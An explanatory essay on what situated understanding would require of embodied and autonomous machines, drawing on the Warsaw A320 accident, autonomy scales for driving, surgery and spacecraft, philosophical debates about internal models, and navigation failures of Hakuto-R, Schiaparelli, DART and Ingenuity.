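# Embodied and autonomous AI in robotics, surgery, driving and spaceflight: what understanding its situation would require

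## What it means for a machine to know its situation

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a car, a surgical robot, a spacecraft or a humanoid in a warehouse. The machine is autonomous to the extent that it does its task without a human at the controls. Engineers have become good at making these machines detect objects and move skillfully. Making them act suitably in their circumstances has been harder, because the same object or stretch of open road can call for different actions depending on what is happening around it.

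The difficulty is older than machine learning. It caused trouble in 1993 in a system that consisted of a few fixed rules.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 came in to land at Warsaw while a storm front crossed the airfield. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than usual and banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the pilots tried the wheel brakes and pulled the reverse-thrust levers, with almost no effect. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

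The delay came from the conditions that the aircraft's computers used to decide whether it had landed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, would extend only if weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main legs (at least 6,300 kilograms on each) or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override these conditions for either system. The investigators are less consistent about the wheel brakes. They describe a separate wheel-speed condition in one place, but write elsewhere that all three systems armed only when the left leg came down. The brakes began to work about four seconds after that.

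The left shock absorber really was uncompressed, and nothing in the report suggests a faulty sensor. The error was in concluding "not yet landed" from that reading. The designers had built in that inference, assuming that a landed aircraft rests on both legs. They had good reason to want some kind of lock, since spoilers or reversers that open in flight can make an aircraft crash.

The pilots made the opposite mistake. According to the Main Commission, the bounce of the right leg gave them the false impression that both legs were down, and they kept trying to brake when they could still have taken off again. They also did not react when their instruments showed a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. The investigators listed the crew's decisions first among the causes and the braking logic second, together with a manual that gave too little information on how much runway a faster landing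 needs. Still, the aircraft covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns, more than twice the extra runway it would have needed to stop, which the investigators estimated at about 310 metres.

Harper defended the logic in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000). Harper argued that it was correct to delay braking, because brakes that grip while the weight sits unevenly on the wheels can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway, and that the danger came from weather and speed beyond the design's limits. (Harper blames this on wrong wind information from air traffic control, but the official report puts the main cause elsewhere.) The defence works better for the brakes than for the spoilers, whose job is to press the weight onto the wheels. The investigators asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override. Even if Harper is right that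 the rules were sound within certain limits, no part of the system could detect that this landing had gone outside them.

### From sensing to control

A modern self-driving car has a longer path from measurement to movement, which Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Sensing produces raw measurements: camera images, radar echoes and distances from lidar (a laser scanner). Perception turns these into a description of what is present and where, such as a map of occupied and free patches of road. It also uses the state estimate, the system's running best guess of its own position, speed and orientation, with an uncertainty attached. Planning turns the description into a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point. Control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands,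 which the actuators carry out.

Each stage works with what the previous one passes on. If perception outputs only "free space", the planner cannot recover why the space is free or how long it will stay free. At Warsaw, the description of the landing consisted of a few yes-or-no conditions.

The usual account of where a grasp of the situation enters this chain comes from the study of human operators such as pilots. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined situation awareness as three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their future. Ullrich and colleagues apply these levels to driving using two scenes in which the free space ahead looks much the same. One is a highway with a traffic jam in the right-hand lane. The other is a street beside a school, with a school bus waiting on the left and parked cars on the right.

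Endsley's first level is the perception stage, and its output is nearly the same for the two scenes. They differ in comprehension. On the street, school has just let out, so children may step out from between the parked cars, and the legal speed may be too fast even though the road is empty at the moment. On the highway, the traffic rules make it reasonable to use the open lane. Projection then means estimating where a child could be in two seconds and whether the car could stop in time, which overlaps considerably with the planning stage. The date also matters, because a school holiday changes the situation even though the street's geometry stays the same.

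Comprehension therefore falls between perception and planning and overlaps with both, without a stage of its own in the chain. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for humanoid robots. It limits sensing to hardware and low-level signal processing, with no understanding of meaning, and puts situational awareness in a separate, cognitive part of the design.

The one-way chain is also a simplification. A car that has recognised a school street should direct more of its perception to the gaps between parked cars, and what other drivers will do depends partly on what the car does next. Engineers like to verify each module separately, but Ullrich and colleagues argue that once the modules feed back into one another, the whole system can misbehave even when every value passed between them is permissible.

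### Six capacities

Endsley's levels, as applied to driving, mostly concern the surroundings. A machine that acts must also keep track of itself. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's environment into the World, both physical and social, and the Self, meaning its own hardware, software and knowledge. Situated understanding, as a working term, covers both. It consists of six capacities that let a system act suitably in the circumstances it is actually in:

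- Own position and motion: where the machine is, which way it faces and how fast it is moving.
- Meaning: what the things around it imply for its next action, as a waiting school bus implies children.
- Hidden things and futures: what is out of view, and what will probably happen next.
- Stage of the task: what is finished, what remains, and whether the last step worked.
- Fit of plan to conditions: whether the plan still suits the ground, the weather or the tissue.
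- Own limits: when its picture of the situation is no longer reliable.

The A320's logic failed at the fourth of these capacities, since "landed" is a stage of a task, and it lacked the sixth entirely. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine with all six would understand anything, but each capacity is something a machine can do or fail to do, so tests can provide evidence about it.

### What autonomy levels measure

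Public discussion of these machines usually focuses instead on their level of autonomy, which ranks how much of a task the machine does without a human. The best-known scale is for driving and comes from SAE International, an engineers' standards body. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by what the human and the system each do. Up to level 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system can bring itself to a safe state without that person, and level 5 extends this to all the roads and conditions a human driver could manage.

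Surgeons have adapted the idea of an automation scale from driving. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* gives one version, with level names that largely parallel those for driving.

| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No autonomy |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Robot assistance |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Task-level autonomy |
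| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Supervised autonomy |
| 4 | High driving automation | High-level autonomy |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Full autonomy |

ECSS (2025), the European standards organisation for spaceflight, uses four levels of autonomy for spacecraft. At E1, controllers on the ground run the mission in real time. At E2, the craft carries out a schedule the controllers have stored on board. At E3, it adapts its operations to events, and at E4, it replans its mission to reach a goal.

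SAE International states that the driving levels refer to the role each actor is expected to play, regardless of how it actually performs. The levels also allow tight limits on a system's operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times of day) in which designers intend it to work. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. In another, a level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle is still level 4 even though it failed to work out what the bag meant for its route.

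Surgery offers a more extreme case. In laser surgery to correct eyesight, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. With robots that mill bone for joint implants, the surgeon similarly approves a plan, lines it up with the patient's bone, and supervises while the robot cuts. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate both at level 4, but acknowledge that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. They describe the cardiac pacemaker as effectively level 5, because it senses and acts for years with no clinician involved.

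Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, give a lower rank, level 3, to TSolution One, a bone-milling robot of this kind, and found no level 4 robots among those US regulators had cleared. Whichever rank is right, the robot needs to understand very little, because people do most of the understanding beforehand by choosing the plan and holding the surroundings still. TSolution One cannot tell one type of tissue from another, so a surgeon first has to move skin and fascia out of its path. Lee and colleagues add that autonomy levels do not fully capture risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

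Sifakis holds that autonomy grows with the range of goals an agent can pursue, a measure that would rank the machines differently. A car that only keeps its lane has little autonomy, while one that handles overtaking and busy intersections has far more. An eye laser would score near the bottom. The official scales don't measure this range, though it is closer to what people tend to imagine when they hear "level 4".

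### When the surroundings are not fixed

Early mobile robots owed much of their success to prepared surroundings. Harper describes machines built on a sense-model-plan-act design, an ancestor of the driving chain, that stacked simple blocks quite well in rooms with plain, single-coloured walls. Outdoors, among ordinary objects, they failed almost completely and either stood still or bumped into things.

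Learned systems have their own form of this weakness. Engineers train a policy, the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, on experience. In imitation learning, that experience consists of recorded demonstrations by skilled people. The policy can fail under distribution shift, when the conditions it meets in use differ from those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues report that many current algorithms for handling objects often fail when the camera's viewpoint departs from the training data, which could happen when a humanoid turns its head.

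Distribution shift can occur even when a system stays within its operational design domain. Designers state the domain in human terms, such as "city streets in dry weather", but the training data covers only what somebody happened to record there. A sunny street can meet every stated condition and still contain something absent from the training data.

Researchers use two newer kinds of model to try to widen the range of situations a robot can handle. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements. A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, often given the robot's own action. Tests of surgical robots differ in how closely they reproduce real surgery. Ex vivo tests use tissue removed from the body or from a dead animal, while in vivo tests are done on a living body, which bleeds and breathes.

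Designers can also plan for the machine to be wrong sometimes. A runtime monitor is a separate check that raises an alarm when something looks wrong during operation. ECSS requires a spacecraft's failure detection to be independent of its normal control functions, for example by using different sensors. ECSS also does not let the detection trigger on a single reading of a parameter, which would cause too many false alarms.

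After an alarm, a system that cannot continue safely switches to a fallback, which for a spacecraft is safe mode. The ECSS rules require safe mode to bring the craft to a stable, safe condition from any possible starting point and to keep radio contact with the ground possible. Only ground controllers may order the return to normal operation. Safe mode must not depend on values left over from earlier operation, apart from some saved context such as which units are working, so the craft can protect itself without working out what went wrong. A deep-space probe should be able to stay in safe mode for ten days longer than the longest period when the Sun blocks contact.

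A car in fast traffic has no fallback like drifting for weeks, and the A320 had only a few seconds in which it could still take off again. How good a fallback has to be depends on the setting, which is one reason developers argue that a system is safe separately for each use. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

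## Rival accounts of what understanding requires

The six capacities describe what a machine must be able to do, but people who study minds or build robots have disagreed for decades about what must be inside it. Some think it needs an internal model of its surroundings, while others think such models mostly hinder it. Others think it needs a body and a social life, or a stake in the outcome. Many engineers would not try to answer the question.

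### Internal models

The most ambitious argument for internal models comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that any successful controller must model what it controls. They concluded that a brain, too, must learn by building models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The less the outcome varies, the better the regulation. They measure this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. A regulator isn't optimal if it sometimes meets the same state with two different responses that lead to different outcomes, because using the response with the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy. In an optimal regulator, then, all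 the responses used in a given state lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one of them and discard the rest, leaving a mapping that assigns one response to each state.

That mapping is all that "model" means in the theorem. A car in gusty wind might steer left when the gust comes from the left, right when it comes from the right, and straight ahead when the air is calm. A table with those three entries would qualify as a model, though it couldn't predict the next gust. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mapping may even give the same response to every state. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, because they are needlessly complex. Their measure rewards any steady outcome, so a heating system that held a room at exactly 40 degrees would get a perfect score.

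Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by changing what "model" means. They treat the agent and its environment as coupled machines and label some of their joint states as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that can occur with it in that set, and call the list the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change with each sensor reading consistently with how the environment works.

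Every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but so can a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore a "belief" about the door that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and place many real systems between the two.

Demanding competence at many different tasks rules out the doorstop. Richens and colleagues consider an agent in a finite, fully observed environment that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, they can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The method is to offer the agent a bet. Its first move commits it either to seeing that transition at most k times in a fixed number of attempts, or to seeing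 it more than k times. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier side, so the value of k at which it switches reveals roughly what P is. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a fifty-fifty transition and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.1 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

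The same paper shows that a model is unnecessary for an agent that aims only at the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. The theorem also allows the error to be large relative to a transition's probability P when that transition is rare. An agent could therefore do well at most long tasks without having learned about unusual events, which are often the ones that matter on roads or in operating theatres.

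An agent may also not use the information that an outsider can extract from its policy. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only to have shown that the policy encodes a model, whatever the agent does with it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) strengthens the worry by extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment. Cifuentes found that the theorem holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. For the goals used in the proof, the agent can wander at random after its opening choice and still be acting optimally, and it may reach a goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for slowness, as physical machines nearly always are.

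Defenders of models can reply that long and varied tasks still require information about how the world works, wherever it is stored. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support prediction or decisions. By this definition, even a policy trained only to act may contain an implicit world model. The definition is reasonable, but it makes "the robot has a world model" a weak claim unless one also specifies what the model predicts and how accurately.

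### Using the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that robots should mostly do without such models. He rejected the sense-model-plan-act design and built his machines from layers of simple behaviours that ran in parallel, each with its own connections from sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided collisions, the next made it wander, and a third steered it towards distant places that its sensors picked out. Some layers could override others, but none held a description of the room. Brooks considered the world its own best model because it is never out of date, so the robot sensed a wall again whenever it needed the wall's position.

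Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, uses a jigsaw puzzle to explain why acting without planning can work well. A player doesn't need to look ahead, because the shape of the gap determines which piece fits and a correct placement never gets in the way of a later one. In general, perception can replace planning when enough cues are visible and no action has irreversible bad effects later.

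Kirsh objects that much human activity isn't like that. Predicting what other people will do, guarding against a danger that is still out of range, taking advice and working out how much paper will wrap a parcel all depend on something the senses don't currently supply. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, thought for similar reasons that scepticism about representations went further than the evidence supported, though they valued the challenge and treated representation as a matter of degree. They called the cases that are difficult for sceptics "representation-hungry". In one of their examples, quoted in Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, macaques avoid fighting a rival they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to its aid. The grooming is over by the time a macaque decides whether to fight, so the macaque has to rely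 on something it retained.

Facchin, who sides with the sceptics, replies that the objection wrongly assumes that the surroundings usually lack the necessary information. This reply is somewhat convincing for the school street described earlier. The children behind the parked cars are hidden, but the bus and the parked cars are in plain view, and a car could learn to slow down in response to those cues directly. The reply is less convincing if a child ran behind a van three seconds ago and the camera now shows only the van. The car then needs some trace of what it saw, even if that trace is much simpler than a map.

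### Relevance, bodies and other people

Neither side has yet explained how a machine would tell which of the countless facts about a situation matter, a difficulty known as the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version in 1969. A program that reasons in logic about an action also needs a way to work out what the action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider version in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb.

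A robot has to get a battery out of a room that also contains a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that checks the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting on another irrelevant proof, when the bomb goes off. A third robot has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, identifying thousands of them and listing each one as something to ignore.

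Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that more facts and rules could never enable a machine to tell which facts matter. That depends on the context, so the machine needs rules for recognising contexts. Those rules also apply only in certain contexts, so it needs further rules, and so on without end. In Physics World's summary of his conclusion, there is no "frame of all frames". Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they never begin with a neutral list of facts. They have bodies with needs and skills, and they grow up among others who use the same things for the same purposes, so a door already looks like a way out. Dreyfus did not think Brooks had solved the problem either. In his view, Brooks's robots responded only to a few fixed features, so they never had to handle changes in what was relevant.

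Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, reached a related view by filming pairs of people as they struggled with a photocopier. Its computerised help system matched their actions against a stored plan. It could detect button presses and a few other events, but not the users' conversation or confusion. Sometimes people misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, so the system moved on to the next step while they were lost. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people use a plan as a resource as they act, but it does not determine what they do. Canoeists, for example, may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water they rely on skill.

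Critics of Suchman objected that a planning program can also respond to its surroundings. Suchman later stressed that her book did not deny that people plan, and that planning is something people do in particular circumstances. This narrows the disagreement to how a plan is fitted to events and whether the machine has access to the events that matter.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that there wasn't one. That is a fair criticism of any claim that machines can never do something. By 1992 Dreyfus had conceded that neural networks, which learn from examples, escape part of his argument because they need no stored rules of relevance. He maintained that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared much of their bodies, needs and desires. This claim is better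 than his original one because a machine could disprove it.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks existing AI systems lack a commitment to the world they represent. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning, the skilled processing of representations, from judgment, which is deliberation that aims to get the world right and to act responsibly in it. Smith thinks existing computers reckon, often far better than people do. To judge, a system would have to treat its descriptions as answerable to the world, give up those that don't fit, and care about being wrong. Smith doesn't rule this out for machines, but argues that no current approach to AI leads there.

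The A320's computers at Warsaw, for example, had no way to treat "landed" as a description that might fit a particular landing badly.

An engineer could object that caring adds nothing here, since independent sensors and a rule for handling conflicts between them would have helped without it. Smith could reply that designers write such checks in terms of categories they have already chosen, so the checks can miss a situation that doesn't fit those categories. Fixed checks do have this limit, but it is less clear that caring is the remedy. A system with broader and more flexible checks might cope with the same situations, and Smith offers no test that would distinguish it from a system that cares.

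### Judging by behaviour alone

On the deflationary view, a machine that behaves reliably under its stated conditions understands enough, and asking for more is a distraction. Conant and Ashby describe a corresponding sense in which two "black boxes" are identical if equal inputs give equal outputs, whatever happens inside. Eye lasers and pacemakers fit this view well, because patients benefit from them without anyone having to decide whether the devices understand anything.

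Tests cover only some of the conditions a machine will meet. Two cars might brake equally well in every test, one because it reacts to the brake lights ahead and the other because it reacts to the shrinking gap. Only the second would stop behind a vehicle with broken brake lights. Richens and colleagues cite a proof that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned what causes what. They argue that adapting to such shifts takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. So success at many tasks under familiar conditions doesn't show that a system will cope when the conditions change.

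A deflationist can add broken brake lights to the tests, but only after someone has thought of that case. Virgo and colleagues offer a better reply. They show that the same system can usually be interpreted as having different beliefs, so examining a machine's internals may not settle what it has learned either. The case for examining them depends on whether doing so helps to predict behaviour that the tests missed.

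### What would count as evidence

Some of these views can be true together. For example, a model might be necessary for long tasks but not enough. The observations below would still raise or lower confidence in each view. Smith's view is the hardest to test, because a critic can always attribute a system's apparent concern for the truth to clever design.

| View | Would count for it | Would count against it |
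|---|---|---|
| Understanding is a good internal model | Errors in a machine's predictions explain where it acts badly, and better predictions improve its actions in new conditions | A machine predicts events accurately but still acts unsuitably |
| Competent action needs little or no model (Brooks) | A machine without maps or forecasts copes with hidden hazards by responding to visible cues | It fails once the cue is out of sight, and adding memory or prediction fixes the failure |
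| Understanding needs bodily and social involvement (Dreyfus, Suchman) | Failures cluster where relevance shifts or people improvise, and persist despite more data | A machine with a very different body and history picks out what matters as reliably as skilled people do |
| Understanding needs commitment to the world (Smith) | Machines carry on confidently after their categories stop fitting the situation | A machine without any plausible stake in the outcome notices the misfit, investigates and revises its categories |
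| Only reliable behaviour matters | Test results predict performance in use, including in rare situations | Machines with equal test results diverge in use, and inspecting their internals beforehand predicts which will fail |

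## Knowing its own position and motion: planetary landings

At Warsaw, the A320's computers drew a wrong conclusion from accurate measurements. Some spacecraft have crashed because their software made a similar mistake about something more basic, their own altitude or speed. A craft landing on the Moon or Mars has no satellite navigation, and nobody on Earth can steer a craft landing on Mars, because signals take at least five minutes to arrive (*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed*, 2025). After a crash, investigators can often compare the position the software calculated with the craft's real one, so these accidents show quite precisely how a machine can misjudge its own position or motion.

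### How a lander estimates its altitude

A lander carries an inertial measurement unit, which contains gyroscopes that measure rotation and accelerometers that measure acceleration. Starting from the last known position and speed, the software adds up these measurements to estimate where the craft is now. This method, called dead reckoning, needs no view of the outside, but small errors accumulate, so the software corrects its estimate with an instrument that observes the ground, such as a radar, a laser rangefinder or a camera.

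The usual way to combine the two is a Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. Altitude alone is enough to show how it works. The filter keeps a predicted altitude x and a variance P, the square of the prediction's typical error. P grows with every step of dead reckoning. When the altimeter delivers a reading z, whose own errors have variance R, the filter calculates:

- the difference between reading and prediction: d = z − x
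- the variance to expect in that difference: S = P + R
- the gain, or weight given to the reading: K = P / S
- the new altitude estimate: x + K × d
- the new variance: (1 − K) × P

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prediction is typically off by 80 metres and the altimeter by 60. Then S is 6,400 + 3,600 = 10,000, so the two should typically differ by about 100 metres, and the gain is 0.64. If the altimeter reads 50 metres higher than predicted, the filter raises its estimate by 32 metres. The estimate's typical error falls to 48 metres, less than either source's alone. Real filters do the same with many quantities at once. The one on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter tracked 21, according to *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024).

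Sensors sometimes produce nonsense, and a single absurd reading could drag the estimate a long way off. Designers therefore add a test before the update. The filter discards a reading if

d² / S > threshold

A threshold of 9 discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, it discards only about three good readings in a thousand.

### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

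Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the lander flies over the rim of a crater and the ground drops by 3,000 metres. A working altimeter will read about 3,000 metres more than predicted. That is 30 standard deviations, so d²/S is 900, a hundred times the threshold, and the filter discards a correct reading. It will discard the next one too, because the ground stays low and nothing has corrected the prediction. The filter will accept the altimeter's readings again only if the designers let P grow during the disagreement, until the standard deviation of the difference reaches 1,000 metres.

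Something very similar happened to Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, on 26 April 2023. The system worked well early in the descent, when the altitude calculated from inertial data converged with the laser rangefinder's, according to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing. Then the lander crossed a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude jumped. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software wrongly attributed the jump to a faulty sensor and blocked the altimeter's data from then on.

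The lander completed its planned braking almost perfectly, slowing to less than 1 metre per second in an upright position. Its estimated altitude was zero and its real altitude was about 5 kilometres. It kept descending slowly until the fuel ran out, and then, ispace believes, it fell. (The rim explains about 3 of the 5 kilometres. The company's statement doesn't account for the rest, though drift in an estimate that no altimeter was correcting is an obvious candidate.)

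ispace had good reason to include the test, since it could help the lander survive a broken altimeter. But the test only measures how surprising a reading would be if the sensor were working and the ground were roughly as expected. It doesn't compare possible explanations for a surprising reading, such as a faulty sensor or unexpected terrain.

A terrain map would allow that comparison. Suppose that one reading in 10,000 comes from a failed sensor, and that a failed sensor could report anything within a 10-kilometre range. The chance that the sensor has failed and reports a value within 100 metres of this one is about 1 in 500,000. Suppose also that the map shows a 3,000-metre drop on the flight path, and that the lander, unsure of its position, has an even chance of having already crossed the rim. About two thirds of good readings fall within 100 metres of their expected value, so the chance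 that the ground has dropped and a working sensor gives this reading is half of that, or about 1 in 3. This explanation is more than 150,000 times likelier than sensor failure, so the filter should keep using the altimeter and revise its estimate of the ground's height.

Even without a map, a filter could check the altimeter's subsequent readings. If they jump once and then change at the rate the inertial data predict, they are consistent with a working altimeter passing over lower ground.

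The designers could have discovered the problem on Earth. ispace moved the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and later found that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the route to the new site. People had the relevant knowledge about the Moon's surface, or could have had it, but didn't make it available to the software or its testers.

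### Schiaparelli and the altitude below ground

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software accepted an altitude that could not be true. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) traces the sequence of events to the opening of the parachute, about three minutes after the craft entered the atmosphere. The lander rotated faster than expected, beyond the range its inertial unit could measure. For a short time the unit could output only its maximum value, a condition called saturation.

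ESA had earlier put the duration at about one second (quoted in Lakdawalla, 2016). Even one second of bad data matters because errors accumulate in dead reckoning. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, which summarises the inquiry's report, explains that the lander was swinging back and forth while the software treated it as turning steadily at the maximum rate. The resulting estimate of its orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down under its parachute.

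The radar later measured the distance to the ground along slanted beams. Software converts a slanted distance into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. The cosine is negative for angles beyond 90 degrees, so a correct distance combined with an inverted orientation produced an altitude below the surface.

From then on, the lander acted as programmed, but on a false altitude. It dropped its parachute and back shell because its calculated altitude was below the height set for releasing them. The thrusters were meant to stop once a figure combining altitude and speed had fallen low enough. A negative altitude met that condition immediately, so they fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The computer also switched on the systems meant for use on the surface. ESA estimates that the craft fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 540 kilometres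 an hour.

The inertial unit lost data only during the second when it was saturated, and it flagged the saturation. The remaining errors came from how the software interpreted its data, and it had several chances to recover. A lander can't hang upside down from a parachute or fly underground, but Spaceflight101 reports that the software didn't check for either impossibility. It did detect that the radar altitude disagreed with the altitude from dead reckoning, but it used the radar altitude anyway because its designers considered a landing without radar impossible. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the inquiry believed that the craft could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place.

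The designers had assumed that the inertial unit would never be wrong. Their parachute models predicted rotation far below the unit's limit, so they didn't specify what the software should do at saturation, and acceptance tests never measured the unit's behavior in that state. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, remarked that a successful landing would probably have left these other weaknesses undiscovered. This matters when judging a system by its record, because Schiaparelli would have counted as a success with the same software if its parachute had opened more gently.

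### DART and the satellite it could not measure

A large discrepancy between prediction and measurement shows that something is wrong, but not what. Hakuto-R's software kept the prediction and discarded the sensor. NASA's DART spacecraft, launched on 15 April 2005 and unrelated to the later asteroid-impact mission of the same name, did the reverse and also failed. DART was meant to approach the satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for about a day without help. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands because the aim was to demonstrate autonomy.

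NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes how the software got stuck in a loop of resets. Whenever its estimated and measured positions differed by too much, it discarded the estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity readings were consistently wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so the new estimate began to drift at once, and after roughly three minutes the software reset again. An uncorrected error of that size adds up to 108 metres in three minutes.

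Position measurements should have corrected the estimate between resets, but DART's preset gain, K in the equations above, gave them too little weight. This gain had replaced a higher one late in development, and the team had not properly tested the change. When the investigators reran the calculations with the original gain, the cycle stopped.

The team also knew of the receiver fault that caused the velocity error but never installed the software fix, and the simulator used before launch modelled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect. Under the design requirements, the navigation software had to tolerate errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it could not tolerate an error a third that size.

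The constant corrections used up fuel and shortened the mission, and ground controllers could not intervene. A second problem then led to a collision. DART carried a laser-based sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM at close range, but the software would start these measurements only after the craft flew through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite. Because its navigation was inaccurate, DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres and never got the measurements that would have made its navigation accurate.

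The sensor continued to supply the satellite's direction with increasing accuracy, so DART steered straight at the satellite without a correct distance to it. At impact, the software estimated that DART was 130 metres from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 metres per second, when it was actually closing at 1.5 metres per second. A collision-avoidance function had started 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact, but it took its position and speed from the same faulty navigation data. The ECSS rule that failure detection must be independent of normal control guards against this kind of design.

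DART's information about its fuel was also wrong. It began its retirement manoeuvre because its fuel was supposedly at the lower limit, when about 30% was still in the tank.

Of the three accidents so far, DART is the hardest to classify. Its GPS velocity data was wrong, but the error was small and known. It lacked distance measurements only because its own logic had kept them switched off. Better interpretation would have fixed both problems, so DART belongs with Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli more than with the two craft that follow.

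### When the measurements are not there

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, predicted its motion from inertial data and corrected the prediction with an altimeter and a downward-facing camera. The software tracked distinctive features on the ground from one image to the next to work out how the helicopter was drifting. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed this system for flat, pebbly ground and at most five flights. Ingenuity flew 72 times in almost three years, and eventually reached an area of steep sand ripples with few features.

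Ingenuity's navigation system began to struggle on Flight 70, its chief engineer, Travis Brown, told a briefing covered by SpaceNews. On Flight 71, vision problems triggered an emergency landing in which the helicopter hit the sand while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, apparently without damage. Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a vertical hop to help controllers work out where the helicopter was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track.

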